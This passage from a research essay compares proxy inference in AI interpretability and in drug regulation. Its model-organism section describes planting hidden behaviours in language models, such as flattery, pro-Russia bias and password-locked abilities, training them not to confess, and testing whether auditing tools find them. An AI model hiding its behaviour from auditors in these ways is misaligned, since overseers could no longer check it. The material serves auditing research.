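| Prediction | $r^2(\ell_P,\ \ell_T)$ | Log-probabilities from both models |
| Attribution | $r^2(\Delta\ell_P,\ \Delta\ell_T)$ | Log-probabilities from both, before and after each deletion |
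| Mechanistic | $r^2(m_P,\ m_T)$ | Internals of both |
| Cross-level | $r^2(m_P,\ \Delta\ell_T)$ | Internals of the proxy, log-probabilities from the target |

Here $\Delta\ell$ is the attribution and $m$ is some internal signal, such as how much attention the model pays to each sentence. Other choices for $m$ come from splitting the attribution into factors. If a deletion changes the final vector by $\Delta z$, and $v$ is the direction from "false" to "true", then

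$$\Delta\ell = \lVert \Delta z \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert \cos(\Delta z, v).$$

Two models can therefore match in the size of the change, its alignment with the answer, or both. Mechanistic fidelity in this sense is weaker than mechanistic faithfulness, because two models can have similar internal signals without following the same steps.

### What the models agreed on

The study covers eleven models: four Qwen 2.5 models, four Llamas, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. Chlenski and colleagues could read the internals of only five, the Qwen models and the smallest Llama. They ran the three larger Llamas through an API and counted them as closed, although their weights are public. The four benchmarks were BoolQ (true-or-false questions about a passage), WinoGrande (filling a blank with one of two options), ANLI (judging whether one statement follows from another) and RACE (multiple-choice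 reading questions).

On BoolQ, with 3,270 prompts and 27,516 deletions, the median $r^2$ over all 55 pairs of models was 0.718 for predictions and 0.451 for attributions. For pairs with one open and one closed model, the medians were 0.669 and 0.404. Deleting single words instead of sentences lowered the attribution median for all pairs to 0.168.

Random variation explains little of the disagreement. Repeated runs of the same models suggest that $r^2$ would be at least 0.913 if noise were the only source of disagreement. Some of the agreement has nothing to do with what the sentences say, since deleting the question moves most models away from their answers. Chlenski and colleagues took cases where the models had given the same answers and shuffled the attributions among parts of the prompt with the same role and position. An $r^2$ of 0.175 remained. For sentences in the passage, the same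 shuffle reduced $r^2$ from 0.404 to 0.017, so the models do partly agree about content.

Attention is one of the easiest signals to extract from an open model, and it agreed closely between open models, with a median $r^2$ of 0.904 when averaged over layers. But an open model's attention explained only about 0.2% of the variation in another model's attributions. Chlenski and colleagues call this an "access-validity inversion" because attention, which requires access to the model's internals, was a worse guide to causes than deletions that anyone can make through an API.

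This comparison is slightly biased against attention, because attributions are defined as the effects of deletions and can be negative, while attention can't. When Chlenski and colleagues ignored the sign, attention explained about 20% of the variation over all parts of the prompt and 12% to 14% over passage sentences. The size of the change in the proxy's final vector explained 42.5% of the variation over passage sentences. The result is therefore stronger evidence against attention maps than against internal measurements in general.

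### Agreement when the correct answer is held fixed

Training pushes all these models towards the same correct answers, which partly explains why their predictions agree. Suppose the answer to half the questions is "true", and two models each give "true" log-odds that average 5 on those questions and −5 on the others, with a standard deviation of 2 around each average. If the two models' variations around these averages are unrelated, their log-odds have zero correlation among questions with the same correct answer, but the correlation over all questions is $25/(25+4) = 0.86$, which gives an $r^2$ of 0.74.

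Attributions avoid most of this problem because they are differences between two log-odds for the same question, so the shared offset cancels. The BoolQ medians show the effect clearly:

| Prompts included | Prediction $r^2$ | Attribution $r^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.718 | 0.451 |
| Correct answer is "true" | 0.498 | 0.428 |
| Correct answer is "false" | 0.407 | 0.429 |
| "True", and both models correct | 0.214 | 0.559 |
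| "False", and both models correct | 0.197 | 0.508 |

The last two prediction figures are low partly because all the log-odds are on the same side of zero, which narrows their range and tends to reduce the correlation. Still, the gap between 0.718 and 0.451 is weak evidence that models' answers are more alike than their reasons. Stronger evidence that models differ is that attribution fidelity stays around 0.4 to 0.6 in every row, well below the maximum that noise would allow.

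Prediction fidelity remains useful for choosing a proxy. Across the 55 pairs, its rank correlation with attribution fidelity was 0.94.

An $r^2$ also misses some kinds of error. A proxy whose attributions were always half the target's would score 1, and so would one whose attributions were exactly the target's with the sign flipped. A few very large attributions can dominate the score. Closed models sometimes omit one of the two answers from the tokens they return, usually when they give the other nearly all the probability. Chlenski and colleagues left those cases out of the BoolQ figures, so the scores are little guide to how well the proxy matches closed models on their most confident answers.

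The biggest limitation is the choice of tasks. A true-or-false question has an obvious pair of tokens to compare, but an essay or a long coding session does not. Another limitation is that deleting sentences tests which inputs matter but can't show what the model does with them.

### When an open model's explanation can be trusted

Average agreement between two models can hide large differences between prompts. Chlenski and colleagues looked for prompts on which Qwen 2.5-14B was a good guide to GPT-4o. They measured how strongly Qwen's answer depended on a single sentence of the passage, which they call *support*. In the third of prompts with the highest support, the same sentence had the most influence on both models 82% of the time, compared with 47% for the rest. Chance would give 29% in that top third, and choosing the sentence that shares the most words with the question would give 63%.

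Support is more useful than a general claim that Qwen resembles GPT-4o, because an auditor can calculate it without any access to the target. Qwen's confidence in its answer did not work as a substitute for support. The pattern also held for five other models behind APIs, and with a small Llama as the proxy. It was much weaker when the proxy answered "false", often because the passage didn't mention something, so there was no sentence to delete. The proxy was least helpful for the target's own mistakes. When the target was wrong but Qwen was right, the match fell to between 40% and 49%, even in the top third.

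Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024), in *AttriBoT*, found closer agreement. They used smaller Llama models to estimate how much each sentence of a source text had contributed to answers written by Llama 3.1 70B. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several Wikipedia pages, the estimates correlated with the large model's own attributions at 0.94 for an 8-billion-parameter proxy and 0.88 for a 1-billion-parameter one. The squared correlations are 0.88 and 0.77. Model family can't fully explain this agreement, since the small Llama in Chlenski and colleagues' study had a median of only 0.450 with larger Llama models on BoolQ. The task probably matters too. HotpotQA mixes a few relevant sentences with many distracting ones, so different models are likely to rely on the same few.

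Models that agree about deletions may still react differently to other changes. Chlenski and colleagues also rewrote the general instructions that come before each ANLI question. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 are closely related models from the same company, and their prediction fidelity was about 0.84 under the new instructions. But the shifts that the rewriting caused in one model explained less than 10% of the variation in the other's shifts.

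Outsiders can't run these tests on many of the newest models. Chlenski and colleagues had to leave out Claude and GPT-5 because neither family gives users log-probabilities. According to OpenAI's developer guide *Using GPT-6*, GPT-6 models support log-probabilities only with reasoning effort set to "none", and GPT-6 Astra doesn't have that setting. An auditor could ask Astra the same question many times and count the answers, but this would estimate the probabilities poorly whenever Astra almost always gives the same answer. The auditor could instead test the proxy on an older closed model, but would then also have to infer that the results hold for the new one.

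Closed models can also change after the test. Gemini gave identical results in five repeat runs, but the attributions from those runs had a correlation of only 0.925 with the ones Chlenski and colleagues had collected about two months earlier.

### Whether different networks learn the same features

Whether open models can explain closed ones depends largely on the *universality hypothesis*, the idea that similar networks trained on similar data develop similar features and circuits (groups of components that work together). Barez and colleagues distinguish a weak version, in which networks use the same algorithms but encode them differently, from a strong version, in which the internal representations also match. If only the weak version is true, the finding that one model produces "Austin" by first representing Texas might carry over to another model, but the direction that represents Texas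 in the first model would not.

Small networks trained on modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock, may not be the counterexample they once seemed. In 2023, Zhong and colleagues reported that such networks learned entirely different circuits from the same data. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) disputes this, reporting that the networks' internal values have equivalent geometry and topology.

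*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) offers a simple explanation of how the same features can look different in two networks. Suppose one network represents Texas as the direction $(1, 0)$ and California as $(0, 1)$, while another uses $(0, 1)$ and $(-1, 0)$. A quarter turn converts the first set into the second. Without that turn, using the first network's Texas direction in the second network would push it away from California. In the paper's experiments on small networks, features from separate training runs matched after a suitable rotation. Finding that rotation requires activations from both networks, so the method can't be used with a closed model.

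*SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson et al., 2026) trained one shared dictionary of features for four larger open models from different families, each with about a billion parameters. The shared dictionary captured 96.6% as much of the variation in the models' activations as separate dictionaries did. Among the minority of features with descriptions clear enough to count, a description written for a feature in one model usually suited the same feature in the others. The features' causal roles matched less well: scores for how each feature affects the output had an average correlation of 0.48 across pairs of models. Some of the similarity was built in, because training rewarded the dictionary for reconstructing one model's activations from another's, but training did not directly reward shared meanings.

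General measures of similarity can exaggerate how much networks have in common. Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, compared 16 models on 800 reasoning problems using CKA, which is high when the same pairs of prompts have similar representations in both models. CKA averaged 0.875 in the earlier layers but 0.274 in the later ones, which prepare the answer. In a separate control, networks with random weights scored 0.864 and trained networks 0.612, so a high score doesn't necessarily reflect anything learned in training. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found that similarity scores are inflated for larger networks. Correcting for size removed most of the overall convergence, though inputs still tended to have the same nearest neighbours across networks.

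### Which findings transfer best

Simple mechanisms that help with almost any text seem to transfer best. In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Trott (2025) studied previous-token heads, which are units within an attention layer that look back at the previous token. Across nine training runs at each of four model sizes, these heads tended to appear after about 2 billion tokens of training, but their position in the network varied. It is therefore much safer to claim that models of this kind develop previous-token heads than to claim that the head is in layer 3. Trott considers induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict what followed it, especially promising candidates for generalisation. They appear in models of many sizes, at similar stages of training and at similar relative depths.

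Circuits for tasks that combine several operations are less likely to transfer. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) found that these circuits differed between models with different designs, even though each had about a billion parameters. If this is also true of much larger models, such a circuit found in Llama 3 70B would not carry over to Claude or GPT-4.

Transfer within a model family is more promising. *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer* (2026) describes a method that learns to map a small model's circuits onto a larger one. It worked best from a 1-billion-parameter Llama model to a 3-billion-parameter one, and less well across larger gaps in size or between Qwen models. In some cases the mapped circuit reproduced the larger model's behaviour better than a circuit found by searching the larger model directly. However, learning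 the map requires experiments inside the larger model, so outsiders can't use the method on closed models.

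## Models trained to misbehave as test cases

When an interpretability method finds no hidden goal in a deployed model, researchers usually can't tell whether the model has none or the method missed it. They therefore test their methods on model organisms, which are models trained to misbehave. Because they planted the behaviour, they know what the method should find. They hope that a method that finds planted behaviours will also find ones that arose in ordinary training, which again means inferring from a proxy to a target.

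Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 such models in *AuditBench* to test auditing tools. They mostly used versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. An AI agent investigated each model and made ten guesses about what was wrong with it. A separate language model then checked the guesses against a description of the model's actual behaviour.

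When the agent could only chat with the models, it found the behaviour 35.5% of the time. The best tool, which used a second language model to write many fragments of plain text for the suspect model to continue, raised this to 58.0%. Tools that read or changed the model's activations were less successful. One of them pushed the activations in a direction associated with honesty, and the success rate fell to 22.3%, partly because the models often confessed to faults they didn't have. Researchers who didn't already know the models' real faults could have mistaken those confessions for discoveries.

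### How researchers plant a behaviour

The most direct method is to train on *transcripts*, conversations in which the assistant shows the behaviour. For each behaviour, Sheshadri and colleagues used 3,000 transcripts, plus 3,000 ordinary conversations so that the model would act normally the rest of the time.

A model can also learn a behaviour from documents that describe it. For this version, Sheshadri and colleagues generated 40,000 *synthetic documents* per behaviour, describing tests in which a fictional AI called PRISM-4 had shown the behaviour. When they told the trained model that it was PRISM-4, it behaved as the documents described.

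The third method uses *preference pairs*. Each pair has one prompt and two responses, and only the preferred response shows the behaviour. The usual training method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), minimises

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{P(y^+)}{P_0(y^+)} - \log\frac{P(y^-)}{P_0(y^-)}\right]\right), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

Here $y^+$ is the preferred response, $y^-$ is the other one, $P$ and $P_0$ are their probabilities under the model now and before training, and $\beta$ is a constant. The loss falls as the model favours $y^+$ over $y^-$ more than it did before training. If the two responses differ only in that one mentions submarines, most of what they share cancels out, so the model should learn little beyond whether to mention submarines. Transcript training, by contrast, also teaches the model to copy the style of the examples.

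Models trained in these ways often admit to the behaviour when asked, which makes them poor stand-ins for a model that hides its misbehaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore trained theirs not to confess. In the milder version, the models imitated answers from which another model had removed the confession. The stronger version also penalised the original confessions. Averaged over all tools, the agent's success rate ranged from 51.3% on document-trained models with the milder version to 22.2% on transcript-trained models with the stronger one. How the researchers planted and concealed a behaviour mattered almost as much as the choice of tool.

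### Natural, constructed and worst-case models

A *natural* trained organism comes from a plausible change to ordinary training, and researchers use it to learn how misbehaviour might arise. In the best-known example, models trained on narrowly harmful data, such as bad medical advice, began to misbehave on unrelated subjects. To make a *constructed* organism, researchers train a model directly for the property they want to study, such as scheming towards a goal, even if no company would train one that way.

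A *worst-case* organism is meant to be harder to deal with than any real model. For instance, researchers might train a model to hide an ability unless the prompt contains a password, then see whether their methods can bring the ability out. If a method works in the worst case, it should also work in easier ones.

This argument holds only if the test model is harder for the particular method being tested. A model trained never to confess could be a worst case for an interviewer, but the same training may have left obvious marks in its activations, which could make it an easy case for an interpretability tool.

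### The traces that narrow training leaves

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found that such marks can be very easy to read. They studied 33 trained organisms based on models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. For each one, they ran 10,000 ordinary texts through the model before and after the special training and calculated the average difference in activations,

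$$\bar\delta_j = \text{average of } \left(h_j^{\text{after}} - h_j^{\text{before}}\right),$$

at each of the first five tokens $j$. They then converted this difference into words, and also added it to the model's activations while the model was writing. One model had learned false facts about baking. Its difference vector produced words such as "culinary", and when the researchers added the vector, a request for a joke about a barista and a physicist led to text about baking a cake.

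An AI agent that received these results and could ask the models five questions identified the broad subject of the training for 91% of the organisms. The best agent without the results did so for 39%, even with 50 questions.

Minder and colleagues suspected overfitting. If every training document is about cakes, a model can predict the documents better by representing cakes no matter what it is reading. To test this, they replaced each model's activations along the difference direction with those of the original model. All three models they tried became worse at predicting the special training data, and two became better at predicting ordinary text, as expected from overfitting. Broad training on many kinds of conversation left little or no trace.

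Models trained to misbehave have the same weakness as young, healthy mice with an induced disease, because both show the symptom in an unusually simple setting. A behaviour that arose in ordinary training would not come from thousands of documents on one subject, so a method that relies on the traces left by such documents might miss it.

Adding ordinary web text to the training data made the traces much weaker. Once there was as much web text as original training data, the agents could no longer reliably identify the subject of the training. But some models also learned the false facts less well, so the traces may have weakened partly because the planted behaviour was weaker.

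### The Model Organism Lottery

To separate the two effects, researchers need models that show a behaviour equally often but learned it in different ways. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) built 61 such models from OLMo 2 1B and Gemma 3 1B, two small open models. They planted three harmless quirks: a set of eight false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of mentioning submarines in military discussions.

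They used seven training methods. In six, they trained a finished model further on transcripts, synthetic documents or preference pairs, each with and without an equal amount of unrelated data. In the seventh, *integrated* training, they reran the preference stage of OLMo's original training, which its developers had published in full. They changed or added less than 2.5% of the roughly 378,000 preference pairs. The result approximates what OLMo would have been like if its original data had favoured the quirk.

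Szablewski and colleagues also made 96 *distilled* models, which learned a quirk from another model's answers. The teacher was usually one of the trained models, and otherwise an ordinary model instructed to show the quirk. Teacher and student always had different base models, because models with a shared base can pass on traits through data that looks unrelated.

A quirk may be easier to find simply because it shows more often. The researchers therefore adjusted the amount of training and the learning rate until models with the same quirk showed it about equally often on relevant prompts. For the OLMo models, the rate was 75% to 81% for submarines, 23% to 31% for cakes and 9% to 15% for Italian food. The researchers left the document-trained submarine models out of the main results because the quirk showed in ordinary conversation with the OLMo versions.

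They then tried four interpretability methods, applying each to the difference in activations between a model with the quirk and an earlier version without it:

- An *activation oracle* is a language model trained to describe activations in words.
- *Steering* adds the difference to the model's activations as it writes, and another language model looks for a theme in the text.
- The *logit lens* treats activations from inside the network as if they were the final vector and reads off the likeliest tokens.
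- The *Jacobian lens* does the same after correcting for how later layers usually transform the activations.

In the tests of the oracle and steering, an investigator model had to name the quirk without being told what it was. The test of the two lenses was easier, because a judge that already knew the quirk picked out the relevant tokens.

The submarine models show how much the training method can matter. The scores below are the average total probability that the logit lens gave to submarine-related tokens among its top 100:

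| Training method (OLMo) | Shows the quirk | Score at last layer | Score one layer earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated preference pairs | 80.5% | 0.034 | 0.012 |
| Preference pairs with unrelated data | 77.5% | 0.095 | 0.073 |
| Preference pairs alone | 74.9% | 0.208 | 0.101 |
| Transcripts with unrelated data | 76.6% | 0.162 | 0.008 |
| Transcripts alone | 75.2% | 0.687 | 0.003 |

At the last layer, the highest score is 20 times the lowest, although the models mention submarines about equally often. The model trained on transcripts alone scores highest at the last layer but lowest one layer earlier. Someone who tested the logit lens on one model at one layer could conclude that it works very well or hardly at all.

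The more realistic models were often the hardest to interpret. Using the activation oracle, the investigator identified the quirk 41.1% of the time across the trained models, but only 10.8% for those with integrated training. Integrated models also had the lowest or second-lowest steering score in nearly every comparison. The logit lens gave a different ranking for Italian food, but those scores were close to chance.

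Part of this gap may come from how the models were compared. The integrated models started from a checkpoint before the preference stage, so their difference vectors probably contain everything else they learned in that stage as well as the quirk. The test is still fair, since an auditor looking for a behaviour that arose in ordinary training would have the same difficulty.

Distillation had a similar effect and took far fewer resources. The oracle's accuracy averaged 16.3% on students distilled from trained models, and 5.6% when the teacher had learned from preference pairs. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that ordinary methods of planting a quirk leave a trace of the unnatural training text, and that students lack this trace because the quirk appears in their training data only among the teacher's normal answers.

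Mixing in unrelated data did not reliably hide a quirk, contrary to what Minder and colleagues had found. In eight comparisons between OLMo models, it clearly lowered the oracle's accuracy in two, raised it in two and made little difference in four. The earlier result may have depended partly on how strongly the models had learned the behaviour, which Szablewski and colleagues held fixed. Rewriting the submarine training data generally made the quirk harder to find, but shuffling the cake data made little difference. The ranking of training methods often changed with the quirk, the interpretability method or the base model.

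All of these scores come from comparing the model with a version that lacks the quirk. When the researchers applied the logit lens to the submarine models alone, none scored above about 0.00001 at the last layer. Auditors of a deployed model may not have a version without the quirk to compare it with.

The models are very small by current standards and the quirks are harmless, so the percentages may not apply to deception in a large model. Integrated training also changed only one late stage. Szablewski and colleagues expect behaviours that begin earlier in training to be even harder to find, but they didn't test this.

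### Damage done by the training

A planted behaviour can come with side effects. *How to train your model organism* turns its three conditions for a good organism into measurements, most of which compare the organism with its parent model. They cover general knowledge, the quality of its conversation, whether its activations reveal the planted behaviour, and whether a judge can tell its written reasoning from the parent's. If the judge is right a fraction $d$ of the time, the reasoning score is

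$$\min\left(2(1-d),\ 1\right).$$

The score is 0 if the judge is always right and a perfect 1 if the judge can only guess, and so is right half the time.

The researchers applied these measurements to 80 published models that others had trained to follow a hidden rule, such as one for when to buy a car. The average reasoning score was 0.47, so the judge could tell the models from their parent about 77% of the time. Retraining the models on preference pairs improved this score, their general knowledge and their conversation.

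They also planted biases in Llama 3.1 8B that a medical model might plausibly pick up, such as diagnosing rheumatoid arthritis because the patient is a woman. Again, preference pairs did less damage than training on the biased answers directly. The best results came from mixing the weights of the trained and original models,

$$W = (1-q)\,W_{\text{original}} + q\,W_{\text{trained}}.$$

In one example, reducing $q$ from 1 to 0.8 left the bias about as strong as before, and the model began to recover the medical accuracy it had lost. At 0.6 and below, the bias became too weak to be useful.

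Minder and colleagues recommend mixing in as much unrelated data as possible, but the later study advises against adding ordinary chat data without a particular reason. Adding it made the medical models' reasoning easier to tell from the parent's in all six comparisons. With one chat dataset, 11.1% of the reasoning used bullet lists, compared with 1.5% for the parent. These models' activations had revealed almost nothing about the bias before chat data was added, so the two recommendations conflict less than they seem to. Unrelated data may still be worth adding when there are traces of a bias to remove.

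In the same study, more realistic models were not always harder to read. Among 19 models from the Lottery, the logit lens found the quirk more easily in those that had kept more of their parent's abilities, and its score had a rank correlation of 0.76 with general knowledge. In the medical models, tools revealed more about a racial bias when the model had kept more of its medical accuracy, but less about a gender bias when it had kept more of its conversational ability. These are only correlations, but they suggest that damage to a model's abilities can sometimes make a method look worse than it is, so a planted behaviour doesn't always make a test too easy.

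Arcadia Alignment's *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried*, a research note from June 2026, reports another kind of damage. The researchers scored the coherence of each model's preferences from 0 to 1. A model that preferred A to B, B to C and C to A would score low. Almost every trained organism they tested scored well below its parent, even though most had kept their general knowledge. Many also followed instructions less well.

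Some of the AuditBench models repeated their training material for no apparent reason. One wrote about PRISM-4 when asked to continue "Imagine a world". Arcadia Alignment found references to PRISM-4 or its fictional maker in 15.2% of 18,584 outputs from document-trained versions based on Qwen 3 14B, a smaller model than the one in the main AuditBench results. In a sample of the outputs with these references, 41% of the prompts were unrelated to AI.

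Another research team, replying to the note, described a tool that looks for such leaks by finding text to which the altered model assigns a much higher probability than a trusted model does. With this tool, an auditor found the hidden behaviour in 73% of AuditBench cases on average, compared with 58.0% for the best tool in the original study. The improvement could be misleading, because a model that had learned to deceive in ordinary training would have no invented documents to leak.

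Other readers thought the note overstated its case. An AuditBench researcher pointed out that the team had trained the Qwen models in a format without reasoning, which probably explained why some of them no longer reasoned properly. Another reader said we should expect a model trained to be poetic or flattering to follow precise instructions less well, though the loss of coherent preferences might be a real problem. This seems fair. Coherence dropped in nearly all the models, but Arcadia Alignment didn't test whether this changes how well interpretability methods work.

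### What planted behaviours are good for

Planted behaviours are most useful for testing a narrow hypothesis stated in advance, for example that a tool can find a bias that Llama 3.3 70B learned from synthetic documents. The trained model is then the target itself, so researchers do not need to generalise the result to another model. Minder and colleagues' explanation of the traces was also narrow enough for an experiment to disprove. If it was correct, removing one direction would make the model worse at predicting the special training data.

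Szablewski and colleagues also tried sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into features, on 12 Gemma models with the food or submarine quirk. In their main test, only one model scored above the level expected from noise, and only barely (0.062 against 0.057). If a tool can't find a simple quirk even by comparing a model with a clean version, there is little reason to trust it to find a subtler behaviour without one. This conclusion applies only to the tool as they used it, with one set of ready-made features in one layer of a small model.

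AI developers can also rerun part of a model's training with one change to see which differences follow, whereas biologists can't rerun the evolution of mice and people. In a small example of this, called integrated training, Szablewski and colleagues repeated a real training stage with a slightly different set of preferences, which let them study a quirk that the model learned alongside everything else. A company could do the same with its own data, for instance by rewarding one kind of shortcut slightly more often and checking whether its auditing tools detect the result.

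If a plausible change to training produces deception, that shows deception can arise this way, but if it doesn't, a different change might still produce it. Researchers can cover more of the possibilities by planting the same behaviour in several independent ways. Szablewski and colleagues recommend testing every interpretability method on a range of such models, including distilled ones, with the behaviour equally strong in each.

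Rerunning the training requires the original data and enough computing power. Szablewski and colleagues could do it because OLMo's developers had published everything and the model was small. Only the developer of a large closed model can rerun its training.

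## What regulators require before animal evidence counts

Somebody has to be the first person to take each new drug, so regulators can't wait for a perfect proxy. They use animal studies to decide whether a small, closely watched human trial can begin, at what dose, and which side effects doctors should look for. In the United States, a company must send the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) data on the drug's action and toxicity before that trial. According to the FDA's draft guidance *General Considerations for the Use of New Approach Methodologies in Drug Development* (2026), US law doesn't specify exactly which tests the company must run or in what model. Later human trials normally test whether the drug helps patients, however good the animal results were.

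### From an animal dose to a first human dose

The usual calculation comes from the FDA's *Estimating the Maximum Safe Starting Dose in Initial Clinical Trials*, guidance issued in 2005. Toxicologists first find the highest dose that caused no significant harm in each species. They then convert it to a human equivalent. Simply matching milligrams per kilogram would usually give people too much, because small animals tend to clear drugs faster for their weight. The conversion therefore uses body surface area:

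$$\text{human equivalent dose} = \text{animal dose} \times \frac{K_{\text{animal}}}{K_{\text{human}}},$$

where doses are in mg/kg and $K$ is body weight divided by surface area. Its standard values are 6 for a rat, 12 for a monkey, 20 for a dog and 37 for an adult human. For an invented drug:

| Species | Highest dose without significant harm | Human equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Rat | 30 mg/kg | 30 × 6/37 = 4.9 mg/kg |
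| Dog | 10 mg/kg | 10 × 20/37 = 5.4 mg/kg |

The rat is the more sensitive species, even though it tolerated three times the dog's dose per kilogram. Unless they have reason to think the dog is the better model, the toxicologists take the rat's figure and divide it by a safety factor, normally 10. This gives 0.49 mg/kg, or about 29 mg for a 60 kg person. They may start lower if the drug is active below this dose.

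The safety factor protects volunteers who are several times more sensitive than the animals, but it helps much less when the drug has an effect in people that it doesn't have in the animals. TGN1412, the antibody that caused cytokine storms in six volunteers, had seemed safe in macaques at 50 mg/kg. The standard calculation converts that dose to a human equivalent of 16 mg/kg and a starting dose of 1.6 mg/kg, but the volunteers received only 0.1 mg/kg.

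A calculation based on the drug's target would have given a warning. The fraction of receptors that an antibody occupies is roughly

$$\frac{C}{C + K_d},$$

where $C$ is its concentration and $K_d$ is the concentration at which it occupies half of them. For a 70 kg man, 0.1 mg/kg is 7 mg. Spread through about 2.5 litres of plasma, that makes a concentration of about 19 nanomolar. TGN1412's $K_d$ was about 1.9 nanomolar, so the first dose would have occupied some 90% of the CD28 receptors it could reach. Occupying only 10% would have taken about 0.001 mg/kg, a hundredth of the dose.

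The European Medicines Agency (EMA) built this reasoning into a 2007 guideline, revised in 2017. For high-risk drugs, developers use data from human cells as well as animals to estimate the lowest dose likely to have any biological effect in people. They start at that dose if it is lower than the one based on toxicity. They also treat one volunteer first and wait before treating the others. In London, the six men had received the antibody about ten minutes apart.

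Developers also began testing such antibodies on human blood and immune cells. The FDA's April 2025 *Roadmap to Reducing Animal Testing in Preclinical Safety Studies* recommends these tests, including whole-blood versions, for identifying any antibody that might cause a dangerous release of cytokines. That recommendation is too optimistic, because the study it cites for these tests reports that whole-blood versions predict the TGN1412 reaction poorly.

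### The Animal Rule

Researchers can't expose volunteers to anthrax or nerve gas to test whether a drug works, and they can't plan a trial around an attack that may never happen. For such cases the FDA (2002) adopted the Animal Rule (21 CFR 314.600 and following, with parallel regulations for biological products). It allows approval based on animal evidence of effectiveness, but only for serious or life-threatening conditions caused by biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear substances, and only if no other route to approval is available. The company must still show that the product is safe in people.

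The animal evidence has to meet four conditions:

- Scientists understand reasonably well how the substance causes harm and how the product prevents it.
- The product works in more than one species expected to react as humans would, or in a single species that researchers have characterised well enough as a model of the human response.
- The studies measure something clearly related to the benefit wanted in people, generally survival or the prevention of major illness.
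- Data from animals and people make it possible to choose an effective human dose.

The condition on mechanism requires the kind of knowledge that LaFollette and Shanks thought an inference from animals to humans needed. The condition on species is weaker than it looks, because two species are better than one only if they don't both differ from people in the same way, and because animals can be "expected" to react like humans only if somebody already has grounds for thinking they will.

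The smallpox drug tecovirimat is an example. Smallpox no longer exists outside a few laboratories, so there are no patients to test the drug on. The developers instead infected monkeys with monkeypox virus and rabbits with rabbitpox virus, both close relatives of the smallpox virus. At the effective doses, more than 90% of the treated animals survived, while most of the untreated animals died. The developers tested safety in 359 healthy volunteers and chose a dose that gave people higher blood levels of the drug than those that had protected the monkeys. The FDA's *Animal Rule Information* page gives the approval date as 13 July 2018. In more than 20 years, the FDA has approved fewer than 20 products this way.

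The company must submit a plan for studying the product in people, and carry it out if an emergency ever makes this feasible and ethical. The FDA can restrict who distributes the product and how. Patients must be told that the evidence of effectiveness came from animals alone. The FDA may withdraw approval if a later study fails to confirm the benefit or if the company doesn't pursue the study diligently.

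Outbreaks of mpox, the human disease caused by monkeypox virus, later gave researchers a partial test of tecovirimat. In a trial of almost 600 patients in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, lesions healed no faster with the drug than with placebo. This is disappointing because the key monkey studies used the same virus. But the monkeys had received a dose of virus meant to kill them, while fewer than 2% of the trial's patients died, too few to show whether the drug saves lives. People with mpox are also only a proxy for people with smallpox, so the approval rests on much the same evidence as before.

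### Surrogate endpoints

By emphasising survival, the Animal Rule avoids a second inference from proxy to target, in which a measurement in patients stands in for the outcome they care about. Such a measurement, for example blood pressure or tumour size, is called a *surrogate endpoint*. Trials that use one are faster and smaller because researchers don't have to wait for enough people to die or fall ill.

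In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice set out what a surrogate would have to do. A test showing that a treatment has no effect on the surrogate should also be a valid test that it has no effect on the true outcome. If $Z$ is the treatment, $S$ the surrogate and $T$ the true outcome, the usual criteria are that

1. $Z$ affects $S$;
2. $Z$ affects $T$;
3. $S$ is associated with $T$;
4. once $S$ is known, $Z$ gives no further information about $T$, or $P(T \mid S, Z) = P(T \mid S)$.

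The fourth criterion is the demanding one, because it requires the treatment's whole effect on the outcome to show up in the surrogate.

The best-known failure is the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST), the heart-drug trial that Howick and colleagues cited against Steel. Its surrogate was the number of extra heartbeats. The CAST researchers first gave patients encainide or flecainide, then randomised those whose extra beats had fallen sharply, so they knew the drugs worked on the surrogate in these patients. In the final results, 63 of 755 patients on the two drugs died, compared with 26 of 743 on placebo.

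An invented example shows how a surrogate can predict death well and still make a harmful drug look beneficial. Suppose 3% of patients die if their extra beats are suppressed and 6% if they aren't. Suppression occurs in 20% of patients on placebo and 90% on the drug. From the surrogate alone, we would expect the drug to reduce deaths from 5.4% to 3.3%. Now suppose the drug also disturbs the heart in another way, which adds four percentage points to the risk of every patient who takes it. Deaths on the drug rise to 7.3%. In both groups, patients with suppressed beats still die less often than the others, so the surrogate still satisfies the third criterion. It fails the fourth because, among patients with suppressed beats, 3% die on placebo and 7% on the drug.

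Checking the fourth criterion requires data on deaths as well as extra beats, so researchers must run the trial that the surrogate was supposed to make unnecessary. The result also applies only to the treatment tested, because a new drug can have a harmful side effect that the old one lacked. Statisticians have since developed a less strict approach that measures, across many past trials, how well a treatment's effect on the surrogate predicted its effect on the outcome. This provides useful evidence about drugs of the same kind, but applying it to a drug with a new mechanism is still extrapolation.

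Regulators still use surrogates for serious diseases with few treatments. They approved tofersen for ALS based on a blood marker of nerve damage and required later confirmation of the drug's benefit. Researchers use reconstruction error in a similar way to judge replacement models, but in Ameisen and colleagues' tests, lowering this error did not make the models better at predicting the effects of interventions.

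### Context of use

Regulators approve a tool for a specific *context of use* rather than for general use, because a measurement can be reliable for one drug and misleading for another. The context of use states what the tool is for and which decision it will support. The FDA's draft guidance gives examples such as choosing a dose, deciding how closely to monitor patients, and explaining a side effect already seen in animals or people.

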